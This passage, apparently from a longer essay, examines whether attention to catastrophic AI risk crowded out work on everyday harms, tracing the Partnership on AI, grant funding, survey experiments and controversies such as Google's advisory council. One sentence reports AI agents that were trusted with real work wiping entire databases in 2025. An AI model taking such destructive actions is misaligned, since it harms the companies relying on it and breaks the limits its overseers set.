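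Computer security offered a gentler model, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. This is hard to copy for realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight and there is no maker to warn. In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. According to its *Safety Critical AI*, Meta cited them when it released a large language model. This work treated the two kinds of harm together more than any of the Partnership's other early work did, because a single decision about whether to publish could affect both.

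### What similar bodies did

The IEEE's eleven standards projects, known as the P7000 series, leaned even further towards everyday harms. P7000 itself sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and the others are narrower:

- P7001 to P7003: transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias.
- P7004 to P7006: data about children and students, data about employees, and software agents that manage a person's data.
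- P7007 and P7008: a shared vocabulary for ethical robots, and machines that nudge people's behaviour.
- P7009 and P7010: fail-safe design, and measures of well-being.

Ten of these are everyday projects by the rule used for the Partnership, and P7009 might count as both everyday and catastrophic under a loose reading of that rule. Only the standard on well-being was finished by the end of 2020.

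Organisations that grew out of concern about extinction leaned towards catastrophic harms. The Future of Life Institute had included privacy and fair trials in the Asilomar principles, but its best-known AI projects afterwards were grants for AGI safety research and a campaign against autonomous weapons, which included the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into either the catastrophic or the everyday category, because they don't require superintelligence but the film shows them killing large numbers of people.

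Cambridge had two centres with overlapping staff. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk studied AI alongside engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016, had the broader agenda, with projects on trust and transparency, on the stories people tell about AI, and on aligning machines with human values. Its researchers also led a 2019 review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, on how algorithms and AI were affecting society. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021), a paper from the centres, used the Partnership's SafeLife to study how common measures of an agent relate to the damage it does.

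At Oxford, Dafoe wrote *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) for the group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. He divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance, meaning what people should aim for if they could cooperate. The risks he listed include lost jobs, inequality, stronger totalitarian states, and a race in which developers sacrifice safety. The agenda covers everyday harms mainly when they become very large, such as automation that puts much of the world out of work. A biased risk score in one county would hardly qualify.

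The Oxford group sometimes asked about smaller harms. For a 2019 report, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults on 13 problems in AI governance. These included bias in hiring and criminal justice, an arms race with China, and machines whose values differ from ours. Respondents considered privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and digital manipulation among the most important.

AI Now, Crawford's institute in New York, kept to everyday harms. Its themes were rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure. The last theme covered systems in places like hospitals and power grids but, unlike the Partnership's safety pillar, left out the longer-term question.

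AI Now left extinction out of its remit but still studied many of the same subjects as the Partnership, to which it also belonged. The two differed more in what they asked for. The Partnership's paper on facial recognition explains how the technology works and gives policymakers a list of questions. In its 2019 report, AI Now urged regulators to ban facial recognition and similar technologies in important decisions, according to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*. It also credited community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than companies' ethics statements, with forcing companies and governments to set limits.

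### Why everyday harms dominated the Partnership

A combined remit by itself explains little about what an organisation worked on. The Partnership and the Oxford group could both work on either kind of harm, but each concentrated on a different one. A broad remit allowed staff to study superintelligence but didn't require them to.

The members' concerns explain more of what the Partnership worked on. Lyons told Congress that its activities were "deliberately determined by its Partners", though no single partner could dictate them. Advanced AI was a main subject for six of the 98 partners (6 percent), and two of the 17 outputs (12 percent) concerned both kinds of harm. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful, but they give no sign that the Partnership neglected catastrophic harm relative to its members' concerns.

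Commercial interests may have influenced the Partnership's work. None of its founding companies was known for selling risk scores to courts, so they could support a critical report on the scores with little risk to their business. Microsoft and Amazon did sell facial recognition, and the Partnership published an explanation of that technology. The contrast could mean that companies softened the work, or that dozens of organisations were seeking consensus, and two cases can't separate these explanations. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it doubted that the Partnership was changing how companies behaved. Company influence would explain the tone of the work better than its lack of attention to superintelligence, a subject that threatened no company's sales.

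Everyday harms were also easier to measure, whereas Wainwright and Eckersley had to study side effects in a simplified grid environment. They argued that benchmarks largely determine what machine learning researchers work on, so risks without benchmarks tend to be neglected. Still, the dinner on publication and Dafoe's agenda show that people could use analogies, political analysis and imagined cases to do useful work on dangers they couldn't measure.

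The Partnership on AI's criteria for choosing projects also favoured near-term harms. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists them as timeliness, the perspectives of the partners and the potential for impact. A bail law that is about to take effect is more timely than a machine that might be decades away. Someone who expected that machine to be very dangerous could argue for studying it on the grounds of impact, but would have to persuade partners who mostly worked on other things.

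Staff expertise probably mattered too. Two people launched SafeLife, and one of them, Eckersley, was an independent researcher by the time of the leaderboard. The three fellowships announced for 2020 covered diversity in the AI workforce, engagement with affected communities, and manipulated media, but not safety. Still, the staff were not strictly divided between safety and everyday harms. Eckersley had chaired the safety group, helped to convene the report on risk scores, and worked on both SafeLife and the publication dinner. In his case at least, the combined remit let him move between the two subjects.

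The most likely explanation is that the Partnership worked on what most of its members already cared about, and that its preference for timely, measurable problems strengthened this tendency. The evidence for this comes mainly from comparing a few organisations. Records of which projects the staff and board rejected would provide a much better test.

### The Partnership in 2026

Ten years after its founding, the Partnership on AI lists research on AI safety, labour, public policy, business use of AI, and "AI & Human Connection", which covers how AI affects relationships and trust. The old safety pillar is now simply "AI Safety". Fairness no longer has its own heading, though the subject may continue under others. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that staff still work on synthetic media and want companies' transparency reports to cover effects on workers.

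The most prominent new subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Governing them comes first among the Partnership on AI's six policy priorities for 2026, and its recent reports cover recording what agents do and detecting their failures as they happen. According to its *Agents of Change*, a new steering committee on AI safety is to continue this work.

The Partnership cites warnings from 2025, including chatbots acting as therapists without safeguards and two occasions when agents trusted with real work wiped entire databases. Losing a database is an everyday harm for the company, and it is also the kind of side effect that SafeLife was built to study.

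## Did money or attention for one kind of harm come at the other's expense?

Staff at the Partnership on AI could not spend the same week on bail hearings and SafeLife. Crawford assumed a similar trade-off across the whole field in 2016 by claiming that attention to existential risk distracts from everyday harms, and others have repeated the claim since. *Nature*'s editors urged readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

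People were still making the claim in November 2026, when Mills (2026) interviewed the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick for the Axios article *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thought people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but feared that they would end up unable to talk about anything else, including how to steer companies towards using AI to help workers rather than replace them. Like most people who make the claim, he gave no measurements.

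### Four claims in one

The distraction claim is about cause and effect. It is true only if everyday harms would have received more of something had people cared less about extinction. That something could be any of four things:

- Money: a foundation with a fixed budget for AI can't spend the same dollar twice. But a donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets takes nothing from work on biased software by paying for work on superintelligence.
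- Talent: a computer scientist who joins a project on the control problem might otherwise have studied fairness, or might have built a better search engine.
- Media attention: an editor may run a story about killer robots instead of one about courtroom risk scores, or instead of one about football.
- Political attention: a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings and votes, and officials may feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed one law on it.

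The claim that talk of existential risk takes money and attention from work on present harms could be right about one and wrong about the other. It also needs evidence of causation, not just correlation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into premises and a conclusion, and examines whether such talk caused each supposed effect and whether the effect really draws effort away from present harms. Critics blame such talk for hype and investment in AI, for instance, but the paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that existential-risk talk could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist and openly plays down current harms.

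### "Two growing pies"

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the best-known early reply, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018). Krakovna considered in turn whether the two kinds of work could be competing for money, talent or media attention.

She argued that most funding for advanced AI safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. They would be unlikely to fund safety work unrelated to advanced systems, so their gifts did not reduce funding for present problems. She compared the two fields' funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also thought that the AI safety field was still so small that it had drawn a negligible number of researchers away from present problems. The two subjects also tended to attract different people,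 since someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to choose algorithmic bias.

She conceded almost the entire point about media attention. Most articles about advanced AI safety had been alarmist and full of *Terminator* references, and they had led some AI researchers to dismiss the caricature instead of considering the real arguments. She would be "very happy" if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered today's systems. She did not discuss political attention.

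### Who paid for what

Krakovna gave no figures, but the funders' announcements allow a partial test of her argument about money. Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute was for research on keeping AI beneficial to humanity (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). Most of it was to go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), the existential-risk centre at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy added money to the first round of grants and explained why in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

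The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funded the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the University of Cambridge (2015) announced would study AI's opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". On the Future of Life Institute's website, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described the same grant as being about AI "in the long-term". The combined remit evidently let people describe one grant differently to different readers.

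The largest gift for work on everyday harms went to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) introduced the fund with examples such as loans, jobs and the news people see. Open Philanthropy made the largest grants for work on catastrophic harms. It explained its support for OpenAI in Open Philanthropy (2017), for MIRI in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Hewlett Foundation also funded CSET (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*).

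The table classifies each grant by the purpose its donor or recipient gave for it.

| Donor and recipient | Year | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million | Research to keep AI beneficial | Both |
| Open Philanthropy to the Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.186 million | Extra projects in the institute's first round | Both |
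| Leverhulme Trust to the University of Cambridge | 2015 | £10 million (about $15 million) | A centre on AI's short- and long-term challenges | Both |
| Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight Foundation and others to the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | 2017 | $27 million | AI in the public interest, including fairness and accountability | Everyday |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years | General support, and a role in OpenAI's safety and governance work | Catastrophic |
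| Open Philanthropy to MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Reducing risks from advanced AI | Catastrophic |
| Future of Life Institute to ten research teams | 2018 | $2 million, out of Musk's gift | Safe and beneficial AGI | Catastrophic |
| Open Philanthropy to Georgetown University for CSET | 2019 | $55 million over five years | Advice to policymakers on security and AI | Catastrophic |
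| Hewlett Foundation to Georgetown University for CSET | 2019 | $2 million over two years | AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics | Unclear |

The table leaves out what companies paid the Partnership on AI, because the amounts are unclear. It also leaves out government research funding and the many smaller grants to universities and campaign groups, so it can't show which kind of harm got more funding overall.

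The grants marked "catastrophic" total about $91 million, more than three times the $27 million marked "everyday", but $85 million of the catastrophic total is from two grants, to OpenAI and CSET. Neither grant paid only for work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI was mostly working to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership, which put its executive director on OpenAI's board, than from the work it funded. CSET was to advise officials on security and new technologies in general, starting with AI. Its grant is marked "catastrophic" because Open Philanthropy hoped that well-advised officials would be less likely to cause accidents or an arms race with advanced AI.

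### Mostly different donors

A large gap between two sums doesn't mean that the larger took money from the smaller, and on that point the table mostly supports Krakovna. Musk, the Leverhulme Trust and Open Philanthropy gave nothing to the ethics fund at its launch, and its two largest donors, Hoffman and Omidyar Network, made none of the other grants in the table. The Hewlett Foundation is the exception, since it gave $1 million to the ethics fund in 2017 and $2 million to CSET in 2019. But nothing indicates that the CSET grant replaced another gift to the fund, and the part of CSET that Hewlett supported worked on cybersecurity, which is not a speculative subject.

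Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* also supports her description of its motives. The foundation funds AI governance work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it had stopped worrying about such systems, it would probably have spent the money on its other causes, such as global health, and not on bias. It will even fund work on immediate problems, by people with no interest in transformative AI, if it expects the work to help with transformative AI later. Its list of 37 grants up to 2020 includes one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation but none to AI Now.

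The people who ran the ethics fund did not seem to feel crowded out either. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* mentions the Partnership on AI, AI Now and Stanford's hundred-year study among other recent initiatives and says there is "room for all of these different approaches". That is the polite thing to say when launching a fund, so it isn't strong evidence, but the fund's first grants are better evidence. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists grants to AI Now for research on bias and healthcare, to Access Now for work on European data protection law, and to the Leverhulme Centre, which already had its £10 million and a much broader remit.

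Among the funds in the table, this is the only case where a body concerned with the long term drew on money meant for everyday harms. However, seven organisations shared only $1.7 million, and the Leverhulme Centre's share was for combining law and computer science to make automated decisions easier to interpret before new European rules took effect. That work could be as useful to a defendant with an unexplained risk score as to someone worried about superintelligence.

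The "growing" half of Krakovna's phrase is harder to confirm. Money for catastrophic harms clearly grew, from shares of a few mixed grants in 2015 to $55 million for one think tank in 2019. The table has only one grant purely for everyday harms, so it can't show whether that funding grew too.

Work on one kind of harm could also hinder work on the other by influencing policy, even if the two didn't compete for funding. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful. Many people in the AI ethics community wanted binding rules on facial recognition and risk scores as soon as possible. If a well-funded think tank had persuaded officials to wait, it would have set back their cause. This is only a possibility, since Open Philanthropy was describing its own caution, and its announcement gives no sign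 that CSET planned to oppose rules against discrimination.

### When both kinds of harm shared a budget

Projects on the two kinds of harm had to compete for the same money when a single programme covered both, which separate donors could avoid. This happened in the Future of Life Institute's first grant round, in 2015. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won a total of about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.) The winners included projects on aligning superintelligent systems, AI's economic effects, legal liability for autonomous machines, human control of weapons, and systems that explain their decisions.

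A study of liability and a study of superintelligence were competing for the same money, since every grant reduced what was left for the others. Bostrom's new AI research centre received $1.5 million, while a summit on AI and the future of work received $69,000. A centre naturally costs more than a one-day meeting, so the gap doesn't prove that the reviewers cared less about jobs. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million because it saw that the programme would otherwise have to reject promising proposals, and this was enough to fund all those the panel thought strongest. For that one round, extra money from a donor worried about catastrophe reduced the competition, and work on everyday topics may have benefited too.

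In December 2017 the Future of Life Institute limited its second grant round to AGI, so the round did not cover both kinds of harm. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe. The institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that many new organisations and funders had entered the field since 2015, but that many of them focused on immediate or fairly short-term issues. The institute wanted to fund what others would not. It warned that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from America's National Science Foundation or a company's research budget.

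The results appeared in July. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten projects that received between $78,289 and $276,000 each. They include Dafoe's governance programme, a study of how to stop developers from cutting corners in an AI race, and a mathematical investigation of the control problem. None of the titles mentions bias, privacy or employment. Krakovna told Conn that the round was "more narrowly focused" than the first.

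This is the clearest documented case of work on one kind of harm losing a source of money to work on the other. It also weakens one of Krakovna's examples. She correctly pointed out in her post that the institute's first programme had paid for work on current issues, including economic and legal effects, but the institute had closed its second programme to most such work less than six weeks before the post.

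Still, the case doesn't fit the distraction claim very well. The institute moved its money because it believed that work on everyday harms had gained funders, which is closer to a division of labour than to neglect. That belief was reasonable, since the $27 million ethics fund had started that January. Work on everyday harms could have lost at most $2 million, and probably lost much less, because the institute expected to spend only about 30 percent of the round on economics, law, ethics, policy and similar subjects. Someone studying AI and unemployment in 2018 had one fewer funder to apply to, but probably more in total than in 2015.

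### People and headlines

The grants provide less evidence about whether talent was diverted. Funders did want to draw people into safety research. The Future of Life Institute encouraged applicants who had never published on AGI, and Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would improve career options for researchers interested in safety. But the distraction claim depends on where those people came from. Recruiting a machine learning researcher who would otherwise have improved image recognition takes no one away from the study of discrimination. Krakovna's view that the drain was negligible is plausible for 2018, when the field was tiny, but she relied on her own knowledge of the field and gave no numbers. A count of the researchers who left fairness for safety, and of those who went the other way, would settle the matter.

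Her concession about the press is more awkward for her side, because the press had helped to build the field. Galef's notice of Musk's gift listed coverage in eight publications, including *Wired* and *The Christian Science Monitor*. Six months later, the institute announced its first grants in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened, and its president, Max Tegmark, said the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Both sides complained that talk of killer robots was a distraction, but they disagreed about which issues it drew attention away from.

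Krakovna was also offering something she couldn't deliver, because editors decide what to print, and a billionaire's warning about extinction is easier to sell than a paper on error rates. The remaining question is how such stories affect readers.

### Three experiments on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

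In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

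As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim held for individual readers, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the average change compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
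|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values. Only the 0.18 rise in the first study clearly passed the stricter test. If anything, reading about extinction seems to have made people slightly more worried that AI could cause immediate harm too.

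The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, the largest change in the table. After adjustment, it just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051). Perhaps some readers, after imagining the end of humanity, thought a biased algorithm would matter less. The third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found no such fall. The effect in the second study was therefore probably a fluke, but one failed replication doesn't rule out a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

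Participants were also already more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In the third study, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, though they thought the two kinds would have about equal impact. Reading five headlines did not change which kind worried them more.

### What a survey can't settle

Some readers have taken the result too far. A LessWrong essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

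Rating scales are a poor test of how people divide limited resources. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million has to divide it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank AI's effects or support policies, which is closer to a real choice, but they tested for distraction using the separate ratings. The participants also read five headlines once, in 2024, so the experiments can't show what years of such stories do, or how such stories affected the programme officers writing grant calls in 2017.

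*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. This could happen even if every voter remained worried about bias, because voters don't decide which bills a committee discusses.

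Political evidence from 2016 to 2020 suggests that concern about advanced AI did not distract from everyday harms. The White House's 2016 report and the European Commission's 2019 guidelines dealt mostly with everyday harms, although their writers had heard the case for worrying about advanced AI.

Existential risk had far more political support after 2022, so evidence from earlier years can't settle what happened then. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. One measure could therefore address both kinds of harm, but the order doesn't show how strong the parts on discrimination would have been without the others. The best evidence for the claim would be a case in which officials dropped or weakened a measure against an everyday harm to make time for one against extinction. Mollick did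 not name such a case in his interview.

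## Did combining the two cost these groups credibility?

A well-funded group can still lose people's trust. In the late 2010s, critics accused companies and expert groups of publishing ethical principles to put off regulation, and campaigners complained that sitting on joint bodies with companies did not change what the companies did. Both complaints could apply even if no one had mentioned superintelligence. For example, a company could stall a law on facial recognition with a code that covers only facial recognition. Showing that combining the two kinds of harm damaged a group's credibility would require evidence that people thought less of the group, or left it, because it dealt with both.

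### Ethics in place of law

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible or to delay binding law. Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* is an early scholarly version of the charge, and Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, brought it to a wider public. In slides for the European Parliament, dated the day before the group's guidelines were due, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. A month later, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said that corporations had created an "industry" of it and were funding academic research to delay real regulation. Klöver and Fanta's article gives the example of an AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook funded.

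This definition depends on motive, which is hard to prove. Outsiders can see that a debate took place and that no law followed, but not whether anyone planned it that way. The Commission's group offers better evidence than most. Its 52 members also had to advise on AI regulation, and Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because members feared they wouldn't finish the ethics guidelines in time. The discussion was still on hold in April. Work on ethics delayed work on regulation by about five months, which suited companies that wanted fewer rules. But the reason given was a deadline, and the EU later adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. Nobody knows whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines.

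Metzinger, one of the main people accusing the group of ethics washing, wanted the guidelines to cover more on long-term risk rather than less, and he saw its removal as part of the same failure. In his slides, he listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the issues the guidelines left unsolved, and called the result "short-sighted". He wanted enforceable rules, and he wanted universities to continue the debate with 12.5 percent of the planned investment.

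Hagendorff made the charge against the Partnership on AI. He argued that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves, and called the Partnership "exemplary" of bodies that calm public criticism while the criticised practices continue. He wrote that companies can point to their membership whenever someone questions their commitment to regulation. He did not name a legislator who had dropped a bill for this reason. Some circumstantial evidence supports him. People in the industry had worried about regulation while planning the Partnership, and its bluntest papers criticised courts and prisons rather than its members' products.

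Even if Hagendorff is right about the Partnership, superintelligence contributed little to the problem he describes, because the Partnership's tenets barely mention advanced AI. Microsoft's principles, which he also examined, are only 75 words long, and a list that short can reassure legislators as effectively as a long one.

### The first Asilomar and the second

The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 conference at Asilomar, which scientists already associated with self-regulation. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met there and agreed on how to contain the risks so that the work could resume. Their recommendations became the basis of federal funding guidelines in 1976.

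Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this was a bad model to copy. The biologists avoided strict regulation and confined the discussion to laboratory safety, which they understood, leaving out questions such as who should decide what the technology was for. When several of the original organisers met again in 2000 with philosophers, lawyers and officials, they concluded that the model no longer worked, partly because scientists now had commercial conflicts of interest. Berg warned in 2008 that it would be "too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field. By 2017 companies employed many of the leading AI researchers, so his warning applied more to the second Asilomar than to the first.

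Blue and Hogan are also persuasive about who was missing from the conference. Attendance was by invitation, and the public could read the principles but had no part in writing them. Leading critics of deployed AI, such as Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Timnit Gebru, neither attended nor signed. These absences may have affected the text. Principle 12, for example, gives people rights over the data they generate, but Blue and Hogan point out that it does not cover data that others collect about them. This is a serious gap for someone whose COMPAS score drew on criminal records.

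Blue and Hogan's account of the conference's purpose is less convincing. They write that it focused on existential risk and "doomsday speculations", and that much of it concerned the permissibility of innovation and ways to get round regulation. But the programme they quote includes a session on how to keep prosperity from leaving people without income or purpose, and another on how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, recalled in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that superintelligence took up an afternoon in the middle. In March 2023 the institute also called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect developers. Blue and Hogan respond that the pause letter still assumed laboratories and experts would write the rules.

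Unlike Metzinger and Hagendorff, Blue and Hogan blame the mixture. They believe the institute used the principles to win legitimacy for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and call the principles a "harmful diversion" from known harms. This is good evidence of what two critics thought in 2024, after existential risk had become a public controversy, but it doesn't show that the principles put people off when they came out.

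### Why Access Now left

Access Now spent only about a year in the Partnership on AI. When it joined, it wrote that it hoped to help establish evidence-based policies and enforce accountability for harm to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow.

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter of October 2020 that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Members' views also differed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights assessments and "red lines", including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership was never going to support such a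 ban. Access Now wrote that the pandemic and the protests over racial justice had made the matter more urgent.

The complaint about civil society's role must have been about influence over the companies, which nonprofits lacked even though they made up more than half of the partners. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As a sign of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, though this was a small concession. She also said that work on fairness had influenced companies' internal decisions, but she would not name the companies, so nobody can check the claim.

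Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Partnership, had made a larger change a few months earlier. In June 2020, during huge protests against racism, they temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police. The timing suggests they were responding to public pressure, and Lyons did not list the change among the Partnership's achievements.

Access Now's letter doesn't mention extinction, AGI or long-term risk. It comes closest to complaining about the combination of catastrophic and everyday harms when it cites "radically differing views between stakeholders", but it then explains that Access Now wanted bans and human rights assessments, while others preferred an approach based on ethics or risk, or "sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision. The members were divided over facial recognition, an everyday harm. They would have been divided even if every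 institute concerned with superintelligence had left the Partnership, because the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans on the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers.

The resignation is therefore evidence that a company-funded body failed to satisfy a member that wanted enforcement, but it is not evidence against combining the two kinds of harm.

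### Nine days of Google's council

Google's attempt to get outside advice failed much faster. On 26 March 2019 it announced an external council of eight people who would meet four times that year. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as example topics. The members included Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who had objected to talk of an intelligence explosion, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

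On 1 April a group of Google employees demanded James's removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). In *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), they also argued that AI's potential harms follow historical patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about AI. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that Dyan Gibbens was also controversial, because her company built autonomous systems for the defence industry and thousands of employees had already protested against Google's work on military drone images. One invited member had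 also declined to serve, according to Time. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Bryson thought this was a loss. In Bryson (2019), *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she wrote that the council was going to spend its whole first day testing a proposed face recognition policy, and that Google had deliberately picked outspoken people who would criticise it. She expected everyone to be less safe without that meeting, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council. She also confirmed that Google never meant to give the council any executive control, which supported the critics' case.

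Some outside experts also criticised that lack of power, while others objected to Google's choice of members or to how little it had explained. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of more than a dozen people, including several from organisations that studied everyday harms:

- Rashida Richardson of AI Now said that ethics boards need public accountability and "real oversight authority".
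- Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted a board that could say no to projects.
- Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research.
- Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, complained that the council had only one philosopher.

None of them blamed too much concern about the far future, which the council had nothing to do with. The discussion topics listed in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) include military work and help for authoritarian states, which can involve large-scale harm, but not the loss of control over advanced AI. The council is often used as a warning about corporate ethics boards, and fairly so, but it does not show whether combining catastrophic and everyday harms costs a group credibility.

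Another episode at Google points to corporate control. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who worked at Google and had supported the petition, said that after the council closed, the company told her that to keep her job she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and leave AI Now. Her account, relayed by the AI Now Institute, gives only one side of the dispute, and Google may have had other reasons to want her gone, since she had also helped organise a staff walkout. AI Now dealt only with everyday harms, but this narrower focus did not protect her.

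### Complaints about the mixture itself

The closest anyone came to leaving over combining the two kinds of harm was in Brussels, where two respected academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, reportedly threatened to quit the Commission's group if its text kept the passage on long-term risks. They stayed after the group shortened it. At Asilomar, Dan Weld called the implied urgency of superintelligence a distraction but signed the principles anyway.

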